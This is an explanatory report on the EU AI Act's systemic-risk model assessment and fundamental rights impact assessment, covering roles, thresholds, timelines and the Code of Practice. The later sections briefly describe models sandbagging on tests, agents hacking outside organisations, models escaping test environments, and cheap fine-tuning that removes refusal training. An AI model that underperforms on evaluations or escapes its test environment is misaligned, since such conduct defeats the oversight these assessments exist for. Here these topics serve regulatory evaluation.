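# Systemic risk assessment of AI models and fundamental rights assessment of AI uses under the EU AI Act

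## The two assessments and the law behind them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires two kinds of organisation to assess in advance what harm an AI could do. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers that come with the abilities of such models. Certain organisations that use AI for sensitive decisions about people must assess how their own use may affect those people's fundamental rights. This second assessment is officially called a fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA. The first has no official short name, so this report uses "model assessment".

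A single loan application can involve both assessments. A woman asks her bank for a loan, and the bank runs her details through a credit-scoring tool bought from a software firm. The tool uses a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, which belongs to a third company, a leading AI developer. The developer has to assess whether its model could do serious damage across Europe, for instance by helping somebody build a biological weapon. Before it first uses the tool, the bank has to assess how the scores could hurt applicants, for instance by marking down everyone from a poor district. The developer may well never have heard of the bank, and the bank usually cannot look inside the model.

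### Who is who

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* contains 68 definitions, a few of which determine each party's legal obligations in the loan example.

The large language model is a *general-purpose AI model* because it can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and other companies can build it into many different products. A bank cannot use it on its own. As the legal scholar Mantelero (2024) notes in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, under Recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles) a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The finished credit-scoring tool, which infers a score from data about an applicant, is the *AI system*.

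A *provider* is whoever develops a model or a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, even for free. In the loan example, the AI developer is the provider of the model and the software firm is the provider of the tool. The software firm is also a *downstream provider*, because its system includes an AI model. The bank is a *deployer*, because it uses the tool under its own authority and for professional purposes. The applicant is a person affected by that use and has none of these roles.

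An organisation can hold several of these roles at once. If the AI developer sold its own credit-scoring tool, it would be both model provider and downstream provider, and its duties for the model would continue in addition to its duties for the system (recital 97, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A bank can also take on two roles without realising it. If its IT department rents access to a model, builds a scoring tool around it and puts the tool into service under the bank's name, the bank is both provider and deployer of that system.

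The model assessment concerns only models at or near the frontier of capability. Only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of two kinds of tool must carry out a FRIA. The European Commission's *Article 27* identifies these tools as points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. The guide *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* from compliance-kit-ejs.pages.dev explains that 5(b) is credit scoring and 5(c) is life and health insurance. The bank must therefore carry out a FRIA even though it is a private company.

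The two duties have different triggers. A system is high-risk mostly because of its intended use, whereas a model carries systemic risk because of its capabilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with recruitment. A system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk, while the model underneath may pose systemic risks as early as its training if it develops capabilities that could enable deception or the circumvention of safety measures.

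### Risk, rights and systemic risk

Both assessments define risk as "the probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with the severity of that harm. A remote chance of mass poisoning is therefore a risk, and so is the near certainty that a tool will score a few applicants unfairly. The definition has no formula for combining probability and severity. One way is to multiply numbers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes another, which the Commission chose in a method for EU-funded AI researchers. Under that method, researchers assess each right separately, using four levels for likelihood and severity, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. The harm can take many forms. Recital 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, to public interests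 as well as to rights.

Under the Act, a fundamental right is a right in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, the EU's bill of rights. Mantelero, following the EU's rights agency, treats "fundamental rights" as the EU's constitutional term for what international law calls human rights. The loan applicant can invoke several Charter rights. Article 21 forbids discrimination, Article 8 protects her personal data, and Article 7 protects her private life. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the Act identifies.

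In industries where some hazard is unavoidable, such as chemicals, regulators accept a fairly high risk if the operator has reduced it and the benefits justify what remains. Mantelero finds the same idea of acceptable risk in the AI Act's general approach to high-risk systems, but argues that it cannot extend to fundamental rights. He holds that a high risk to a right is unacceptable unless the Act makes a specific exception. Competing interests can justify a limit on a right only if the limit is necessary and proportionate. On this view, the bank may not simply trade off discrimination against the savings from faster lending. His textual evidence is that Article 27, unlike the rules for providers, does not mention acceptability. This evidence is weak, because Article 27 also has no rule for when a deployer must give up the tool.

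Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. It must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's fundamental rights, health or safety, on public security, or on society as a whole. Finally, it must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which here runs from the AI developer through the software firm to the bank.

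The definition of systemic risk explicitly includes fundamental rights, so the model assessment and the FRIA overlap on paper. It is harder to say how far they overlap in practice. Suppose the language model is biased against applicants with foreign names, and a hundred banks use tools built on it. The harm affects a Charter right and spreads down the value chain. It is much less clear whether the harm is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, since far simpler scoring software can also discriminate.

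### How the Act came to have both

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither assessment. It sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and classed a system as high-risk chiefly by its intended purpose. That approach works for a credit-scoring tool but works badly for a large language model, which has no single purpose. The Council (the member states' governments) and the Parliament added a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models based on their capabilities. According to europeansources.info, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, and they reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

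Mantelero credits the Parliament with securing the FRIA, because the original proposal emphasised fundamental rights but did not properly build them into its risk model. The FRIA came out of a compromise, and the Act remained mainly a product safety law.

During the drafting, opponents argued that the FRIA was superfluous because data protection law already requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky processing of personal data, and a DPIA is supposed to cover people's other rights as well. Mantelero disagrees for two reasons. First, an assessor who uses a DPIA to examine discrimination or free expression ends up justifying the decision in data protection categories, which hides the reasoning about the right at stake. Second, he reports that in practice DPIAs barely cover any right except data protection. The second reason is stronger because it concerns how organisations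 carry out a duty they have had for years.

The FRIA is also related to an older practice outside EU law, the human rights impact assessment, which companies have commissioned for projects such as the Bisha mine in Eritrea. Companies have mostly used those assessments after trouble had started, and could choose which recommendations to follow. A FRIA is compulsory and has to be done before the AI system is first used.

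The software firm that sells the credit-scoring tool must also consider risks to fundamental rights in its risk management under Article 9, as part of showing that the tool meets the Act's requirements. This assessment covers the product in general, whereas the bank looks at its own customers and procedures.

### The timetable

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, though Article 111(3) of the Act gives models already on the market before that date until 2 August 2027. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether the risks come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. The Commission could not fine providers for ignoring this duty until enforcement began on 2 August 2026. By late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the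 Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

FRIAs were due to start on the same day, 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The Commission had proposed a movable date that depended on its own future decision that standards and other compliance tools were ready. The Council and the Parliament both rejected that and fixed the dates instead, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

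The legislators' reasons, given in recital 40, were that technical standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research found that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

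These reasons apply more to the software firm than to the bank. A standard helps a provider show that its tool is accurate or secure, but a bank doesn't need one to describe its loan applicants and complaints procedure. The FRIA was delayed because Article 27 is in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, almost all of which the Omnibus postponed. The missing authorities do matter to the bank, because it has to notify one of them of its results. The bank would also have lacked the official questionnaire, which the European Commission published as a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

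Some high-risk tools may remain exempt from the FRIA even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the Omnibus, the Act applies to "operators" of high-risk systems already on the market by that date only if the design changes significantly afterwards, and "operators" includes deployers. Recital 39 extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. On a literal reading, a bank that in 2029 buys a credit-scoring tool first sold in November 2027 does not have to carry out a FRIA if the design has stayed the same. A regulator could argue that it does, because the recital is mainly about giving providers more time and the duty in Article 27 depends on the deployer's first use. Tools that contain a language model might lose the exemption quickly if replacing the model with a newer one counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for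 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The Omnibus did not give model providers the same relief. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the duties for general-purpose models continue without suspension or delay, and White & Case reads the postponement as confined to Chapter III in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus also left the Act's definitions of an AI system, a risk, a provider and a deployer unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

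So only the model assessment is legally binding for the 28 months from August 2025 to 2 December 2027. The party furthest from the loan applicant writes it, and it covers harm to her rights only where that harm amounts to a systemic risk. The bank may still have to carry out a DPIA under data protection law, but the AI Act does not yet require it to assess her other rights.

| | Model assessment (Article 55) | FRIA (Article 27) |
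|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| What they assess | Systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release and use | Risks to fundamental rights from one deployer's use of a high-risk AI system |
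| When | From development through use; binding since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Before first use, with updates when the facts change; binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Whose harm | The public across the EU | The people and groups whom that particular use is likely to affect |
| Who receives the result | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models | The market surveillance authority, usually a national one |

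## Deciding which assessment a model or use requires

The two assessments have different triggers, so either can be required without the other. A town that ranks benefit claims with a small statistical program must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), even though it uses no advanced model. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess that model even if customers only use it to write poems.

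### Measuring the model

To require a systemic risk assessment, a model must first be general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations of training for models that generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total used in training is the model's training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is still not general-purpose, because it does one narrow task.

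Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

A provider can estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For many large language models, it can instead use the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold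 of 10²⁵. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent, so the model's true compute could be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

The count is cumulative and includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on more specialised data) and the generation of any training data that the provider keeps private. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned to imitate (distillation).

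Because the compute count leaves out the parent model, a company could spend 10²⁶ operations on a parent and distil much of its ability into a small model that stays below the threshold. The small model would still belong in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, because compute only creates a presumption that a model belongs there. But the European Commission says that, for now, only crossing a compute threshold triggers the duty to notify it. The provider of a very capable small model could therefore be required to carry out a full model assessment but not to notify the Commission.

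Providers plan their compute before the main training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate it then and to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold. The Commission treats the start of that run as the start of the model's lifecycle, which includes everything the provider later does to the model.

This seems to conflict with Article 2(8), which, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, excludes research, testing and development before market release from the Act. The two are consistent if the exemption protects models that never reach the market, while a company that plans a release has duties from the first day of training. The Commission interprets reaching the market broadly, to include a model that a company runs only internally, if the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that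 a laboratory uses only for its own research may fall outside the Act, however capable it is.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and has to supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. This should become easier to argue over time for a model just above the threshold, because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays at 10²⁵ floating-point operations unless the Commission changes it.

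The European Commission has ruled out the argument that safeguards have already removed a model's risk. This seems right, because the model assessment is supposed to test whether the safeguards work, and a provider could otherwise skip it by asserting that they do.

Filing an objection does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the objection, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

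The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute (or signs of it, such as cost and energy use), the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A large number of users may not be enough by itself, since Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation, but only if it has new reasons.

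### When a modifier becomes the model's provider

Many companies fine-tune somebody else's model, and the Commission does not want all of them to count as model providers. It counts only those whose modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

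If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a software firm that modifies it becomes the provider only if its own training uses more than 2 × 10²⁵. Training a model to read loan applications takes a tiny fraction of that. A firm that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it must instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This is one-sixth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that would otherwise apply, so the firm has good reason to ask the developer for the figure. A firm that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the notification duty and the duties of Article 55.

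The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. More importantly, compute is a poor guide to how fine-tuning affects safety. A short, inexpensive training run can remove much of a model's learned refusal to help with weapons or hacking. This would meet the Commission's general test because it changes the systemic risk, even though the run falls below the one-third threshold. A firm relying on that threshold could reasonably conclude that it had no obligations.

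A company can also become the provider of a model it has not modified. This happens when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company builds the model into a product that it sells there. The exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Finding the use on the high-risk list

Article 6 sets out two categories of high-risk AI systems. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, and only these can require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A public hospital that buys an AI-controlled medical device therefore does not have to do a FRIA for it, unless the device also has a use listed in Annex III.

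Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It covers only particular uses within each area. It includes credit scoring, for example, but expressly excludes the detection of financial fraud. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance.

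Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This test is hard to apply to general chatbots, which have no particular purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a system counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the system ranking job applicants. The guidelines are not binding even in final form, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

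A system on the list can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm. The article describes four kinds of minor task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improving something a person has already finished, such as polishing the wording of a letter;
- spotting departures from past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing the human judgement;
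- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing the files.

A system does not qualify for the exemption if it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or finances. For example, software that copies job titles from CVs into a table may qualify, but software that scores the candidates does not.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose their methods or adjust measurable features of a system to get it into a lower risk class. Under recital 22 of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only the provider applies the exemption, although they write as though deployers could use it too. The provider must document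 its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the document. The Omnibus deleted the summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry, so an outsider can now see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not why it thought the condition applied.

The deployer has little reason to object to a system being classified as not high-risk, because such a system needs no FRIA. An authority that wants to check for risk hacking will have to request the files.

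### Who owes a FRIA

Article 27(1) requires bodies governed by public law and private organisations that provide public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for every Annex III use they deploy except critical infrastructure. Other deployers must carry one out only for credit scoring and for life and health insurance.

The phrase "public services" is hard to interpret. Recital 96, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, links it to tasks in the public interest and gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private school or a housing association is clearly covered, but a private bus company or a broadband supplier could argue either way.

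On a literal reading, the duty depends on the type of organisation and covers all its listed uses. A private hospital that screens nurses' CVs with AI must carry out a FRIA, but a supermarket that screens cashiers' CVs with the same software need not. In Recital 93, the legislators justify the deployer's role by saying that deployers know best how they will use a system and whom it will affect. This is equally true of the hospital and the supermarket, so it does not explain why their duties differ.

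The exception for critical infrastructure covers the uses in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The exception depends on the use, so a municipal water company needs no FRIA for an AI that controls pressure in the pipes but needs one for an AI that screens its job applicants. Article 27 contains no reason for the exception. Legislators presumably saw these systems as a matter of physical safety, though an algorithm used to decide which district loses its heating first also affects people's rights.

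A lender might also avoid the duty by buying scores instead of a scoring tool. If a credit agency runs the AI system and sends the lender a score, the agency is arguably the deployer, since it uses the system under its own authority. The agency would then have to carry out the FRIA, although the lender decides how a low score affects the applicant.

### What the tool's provider must do under Article 9

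Article 9 requires the software firm, which sits between the model developer and the bank, to run a risk management system for as long as the high-risk tool is in use. The firm identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended. It estimates how serious they are, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and revises the estimate using data from actual use. It then reduces the risks by redesigning the tool where feasible, and otherwise through safeguards, instructions and training for deployers. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

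This duty may help the loan applicant most, because the software firm can change the tool and the bank usually can't. If the firm finds that its system lowers applicants' scores for living in a poor district, it can retrain the system before any bank uses it. Article 9 also applies to all high-risk systems, including the supermarket's CV software, for which nobody has to carry out a FRIA.

But Article 9(3) confines the duty to risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The firm has little control over, for example, whether a bank rejects every applicant below a certain score without human review. The firm also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and for most Annex III systems it certifies its own compliance without involving an outside body.

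The Act also does not define "acceptable". Gasiola and colleagues find that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, from its original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They read the whole Act as weighing harm to rights against the purpose of a system. Their example is emotion recognition at work, which the Act bans except for medical or safety reasons. Mantelero would object to this reading because he rejects the idea of an acceptable risk to rights. The wording of Article 9 better supports Gasiola and colleagues, since the article applies one standard of acceptability to health, safety and rights.

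### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25(1) can transfer these duties to another company. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank that rebrands the credit-scoring tool therefore becomes its provider, although its contract with the software firm can allocate the duties differently.

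A change of purpose can have legal consequences that people don't expect. For example, a city might subscribe to a general chatbot and use it to flag benefit claims that look ineligible. Annex III lists evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use. Who becomes responsible for risk management under Article 9 depends largely on how the chatbot company has described its product.

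If the company advertises the chatbot for every kind of office work and excludes nothing, the chatbot was high-risk from the start on the Commission's draft reading. The company is its provider and the city is only a deployer. If the company sells the chatbot for a limited purpose, such as drafting letters, the city has changed the purpose and becomes the provider. The company must then cooperate with the city. In the Omnibus, the European Union specified that cooperation includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, and made failure to cooperate punishable by fines.

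But the company has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That leaves the city in the worst position, with all of a provider's duties for a system it cannot inspect and no right to the company's help. A prudent chatbot company has good reason to write that exclusion into its terms and keep its advertising consistent with it. A city in this position would do better to buy a tool built for benefit claims.

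It is not settled when a deployer has "modified" the intended purpose. The definition refers to what the provider intends, and a caseworker who pastes one claim into a chatbot has hardly modified the provider's intended purpose. A standing instruction to process every claim this way looks much more like a modification. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The city might also argue that triage is only a preparatory task and so exempt under Article 6(3). That argument could work if the chatbot only routes forms to the right office. But flagging people as probably ineligible means evaluating their finances, which is profiling, so the exemption does not apply.

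### Systems and models already in use

The last thing to check is when the system went on the market, because Article 111(2) exempts unchanged systems that were already on the market by 2 December 2027. The European Commission's draft guidelines still give the earlier cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus has replaced.

A bank that wants to rely on the exemption should ask the software firm for written proof of when it first sold that type and model in the EU, and for a record of later design changes. The exemption has no end date for a private bank, but systems intended for public authorities lose it in 2030.

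The city probably could not use the exemption for a chatbot that it repurposes for benefit claims in 2028. The chatbot may have been on sale for years, but if it became high-risk only when the city changed its purpose, it is a new high-risk system.

A model released before August 2025 keeps its grace period until 2 August 2027 even if it is updated, because the European Commission treats an updated model as the same model. A new main training run produces a new model, and the duties apply to it from the start.

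### Five cases

The table assumes that each system first comes onto the market after 2 December 2027. In most cases, nobody has to carry out an assessment for the companion chatbot, a product that people talk to for company, because companionship is not on the Annex III list, even if users become attached to the chatbot. A version that reads emotions from a user's voice or face would be high-risk as a biometric system, but a private company would still not have to carry out a FRIA for it.

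| Case | Model assessment | Article 9 risk management | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank scores loan applicants | The model's developer, if the tool contains a systemic-risk model | The software firm, or the bank if it builds or rebrands the tool | The bank |
| A private employer screens CVs | The model's developer, on the same condition | The software firm | Nobody, unless the employer provides public services |
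| A city uses a general chatbot to triage benefit claims | The chatbot model's developer, if the model carries systemic risk | The chatbot company if it left high-risk uses open, otherwise the city | The city, if the chatbot helps to judge eligibility |
| A company offers a companion chatbot | The model's developer, if the model carries systemic risk | Nobody, unless the chatbot reads emotions from voice or face | Nobody |
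| A firm fine-tunes an open model | The original developer, if the model carries systemic risk; the firm for its own version, if it used more than a third of the original compute | The firm, if it sells the result for an Annex III use | Depends on who uses the result, and for what |

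## How a model provider carries out a systemic risk assessment

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. It must track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders.

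The article leaves open how to do any of this. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments, most of which describe steps in a single process (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*).

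### Who follows the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, but its first page says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that completes every step in the Code could therefore still breach Article 55, for example if its tests were too weak to reveal a danger. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

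In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was still not listed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were also missing, though this does not prove that they refused to sign. Many of the signatories are small firms without a systemic-risk model, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the code covers.

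A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show that it meets them some other way. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office will probably compare a non-signatory's answers with the Code anyway, since no other yardstick is as detailed.

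The Code often requires methods to be "state of the art", which its glossary defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers accept as best practice. A provider therefore cannot defend a weak test on the grounds that its competitors use it too.

### The framework

The provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing set of rules for all its models that describes how it assesses and reduces risk, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. A signatory must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then review the Framework at least once a year.

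The full assessment is compulsory only before release and after certain later changes. At other times, including during development, the provider runs quicker tests at "trigger points" that it chooses itself, such as each doubling of training compute or each time more staff get access. If the only trigger point is the end of training, a dangerous ability that appears halfway through will go unnoticed until then.

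Assessing risk during development matters more now than when the experts drafted the Code. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Code is clearer than the Act about models still in development, because its signatories agree to assess risk during development as well as after release.

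The provider must also forecast when its models will become more dangerous than any it already has. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories and the AI Office discussed combining several companies' forecasts into one industry view. That would make it easier to spot a company that consistently predicts later dates than the others.

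Finally, the Framework names the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing the process, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Under the arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, so a provider whose head of product signs off the risk assessment would need a strong justification.

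A fictional company, Orrin, illustrates the rest of the process. It wants to release a chatbot model, Orrin 2, and has to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. *All figures for Orrin are invented.* Under its Framework, Orrin runs a short persuasion test each time training compute doubles. In the same document, it forecasts that its models will reach the third of its four danger levels for manipulation in about 18 months.

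### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

The provider compiles its list of risks in two ways. It must always include the four specified systemic risks:

- helping people to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Besides the four compulsory risks, over which it has no discretion, the provider must search for others among the kinds of harm named in the Act's definition of systemic risk, including harm to fundamental rights, and keep those that meet the full definition. It has a great deal of discretion over these additional risks. A poor search is easy to recognise because the final list contains only the four compulsory risks, with no record of what else the provider considered and why it rejected it.

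The Code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. The definition gives special weight to long conversations and to cases where people cannot tell that they are being influenced.

For each risk the provider then writes scenarios, which are concrete accounts of how the harm could happen. The Code does not fix their number or length. Orrin writes three:

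- A political group uses Orrin 2 to run thousands of fake accounts before a national referendum, and each account argues privately with voters who oppose the proposal.
- The owner of a companion app built on Orrin 2 slowly steers lonely users towards an extremist movement.
- A minister's adviser relies on Orrin 2 every day, and it shades its summaries towards one policy.

A weaker set of scenarios would describe only crude misuse that the model already refuses, such as a request to write a fake news article. Leaving out other misuse would affect every later step, because the provider designs its tests and estimates around the scenarios.

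### Information from outside the model

Before it can judge the test results, the provider needs facts about the world that do not depend on its own model. It decides how widely to look for them, and its sources can include research literature, incident databases, market analysis, forecasts, expert interviews, and surveys or consultations with the people who might be harmed.

Orrin studies past influence campaigns and interviews election officials. It finds that a human-run campaign pays about €4 for each private conversation with a voter, while Orrin 2 could hold one for 5 cents. Reaching 400,000 voters would cost €1.6 million with human workers and €20,000 with the model. Even if Orrin 2 were no more persuasive than a person, far more groups could afford such a campaign.

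This information has to influence the design of the tests. A provider that submits a long bibliography and then runs a standard benchmark unrelated to it has not used the research. A bibliography of only machine-learning papers is also a bad sign for a risk like manipulation, which depends heavily on how people behave.

### Testing the model

Model evaluations measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what effects it has. The provider can use question sets, practical tasks, simulations, red-teaming (organised attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and studies with human participants. It must also do some open-ended testing to find problems nobody had thought to look for.

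Orrin recruits 4,000 adults who oppose a minor policy proposal and have agreed to take part in a persuasion study. It randomly divides them into four groups of 1,000 and asks them a week later whether they now support the proposal.

| Group (invented figures) | Now support the proposal | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Talked about an unrelated subject (control) | 2% | – |
| Talked for 20 minutes with a trained human persuader | 6% | 4 points |
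| Talked for 20 minutes with Orrin 2 as customers would get it | 5% | 3 points |
| Talked for 20 minutes with Orrin 2 in its most persuasive form | 14% | 12 points |

The last two rows differ because of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. In the third row, Orrin 2 often declined to argue for one side. For the fourth row, Orrin used a version without refusal training, trained it further on successful arguments, and gave it a short profile of each participant. A determined political group could probably do something similar.

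Appendix 3 of the Code requires this second kind of test. The provider must test the model with at least the skill of the people who might misuse it, and with at least the tools and software it will probably have in normal use. It must give its testers the least restricted version of the model and enough computing power and time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and test methods. If Orrin had tested only the ordinary version, it would have concluded that its model was less persuasive than a human.

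Outsiders can look for signs of weak elicitation. The provider may have counted refusals as proof of inability, cut conversations short, or switched off tools that customers will have. The Code requires the provider to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and more if asked. If Orrin 2 declined to discuss politics in all five samples, the AI Office would quickly see the problem. A large gap between the company's scores and those of outside testers is another warning sign.

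A model can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires methods that minimise this risk but does not name one that reliably works. Reading the model's written reasoning can help but may be getting less dependable. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about signs that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

### Outside evaluators and the exemption from using them

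Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. One of the two exceptions applies if the signatory has searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The criteria for suitable evaluators are still developing, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on the subject.

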